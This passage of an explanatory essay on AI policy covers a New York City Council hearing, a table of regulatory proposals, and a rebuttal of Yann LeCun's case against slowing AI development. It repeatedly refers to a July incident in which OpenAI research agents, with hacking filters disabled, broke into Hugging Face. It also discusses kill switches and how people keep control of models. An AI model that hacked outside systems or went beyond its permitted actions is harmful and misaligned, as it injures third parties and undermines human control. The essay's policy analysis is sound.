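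The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. She said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. Menin called the answer flippant, but it is close in substance to the test Marcus had recommended a month earlier. The main difference is that Dwyer did not say who would judge the case.

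The council was considering several bills that would require outside validation of some systems before deployment in the city, let injured people sue developers, and give whistleblowers a share of the penalties, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Another proposal was a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which Coxon thought might help for a while. OpenAI had a way to stop its agents in July, but a switch would have been of little use until its staff understood what was happening, which is when it stopped the tests.

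The table shows how the main proposals would have applied to the tests in July.

| Proposal | When it takes effect | Would it have covered the July tests? |
|---|---|---|
| **Product rules, which LeCun accepts** | When a product comes to market | No, because most of the agents ran on a research model |
| **Marcus's 2023 safety review** | Before a wide release | No, for the same reason |
| **New York's outside validation** | Before deployment in the city | No |
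| **Liability** | After someone suffers harm | Yes, but only afterward |
| **White House accord** | When a company chooses to comply | Only if OpenAI had applied it to internal tests |
| **The test Marcus endorsed in 2026** | Before a company develops a more powerful system | Probably, if the authority had counted the model as advanced |
| **Sanders-Casar bill** | Before development | Yes |

The July incident is the clearest case against LeCun's distinction between products and research, because the harm came from research and fell on a company outside the laboratory. He could accept a narrow rule about how laboratories contain their agents without giving up his main point, much as biologists accept safety rules for work with dangerous viruses and still choose what they study.

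### LeCun against a slowdown

In September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy". He said that many people who work on AI safety had an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the risk that AI poses to humanity. He said its followers in the laboratories made bad decisions out of paranoia. Amodei has denied belonging to the movement. Even if the charge were true, it would not cast doubt on the attack on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and OpenAI confirmed it.

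LeCun also called the talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This fits poorly with his 2023 charge that Amodei and others were exaggerating the danger to capture their regulators, because a deluded man is sincere and frightening the public is a strange way to make money. Both charges can be true if the warnings hurt sales but keep out competitors. LeCun had some new evidence for the point about competitors, because Hawley complained on 17 September that the executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law. Companies that agree to slow down together could also use the agreement to protect themselves from rivals, whatever their reasons for making it.

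On 12 October LeCun made a fuller case at a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul. He dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said current systems were not smart enough to control humanity, according to 박. He expected AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so that no superhuman machine could suddenly appear. He also said developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

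His first point is true of the agents in July, which could not even find out how their own test worked. But they broke into a company without being able to control humanity. His point about gradual progress also has some support, because smaller versions of the same behavior had appeared in May and June. Gradual progress gives people time to respond, and in this case OpenAI had two months to do so.

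The remark about fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with his earlier call for safety by design. It is also about what a model will say, whereas the trouble in July came from what agents did. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that joined the attack had not been specially built to obey every request, though OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Fine-tuning probably made some agents refuse, but it did not stop the others.

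LeCun's comparison with jets was conditional on developers having proper safety standards. By its own account, OpenAI did not meet that condition in July. A slowdown could give companies time to meet it, and anyone who opposes a slowdown needs another way to make sure companies do.
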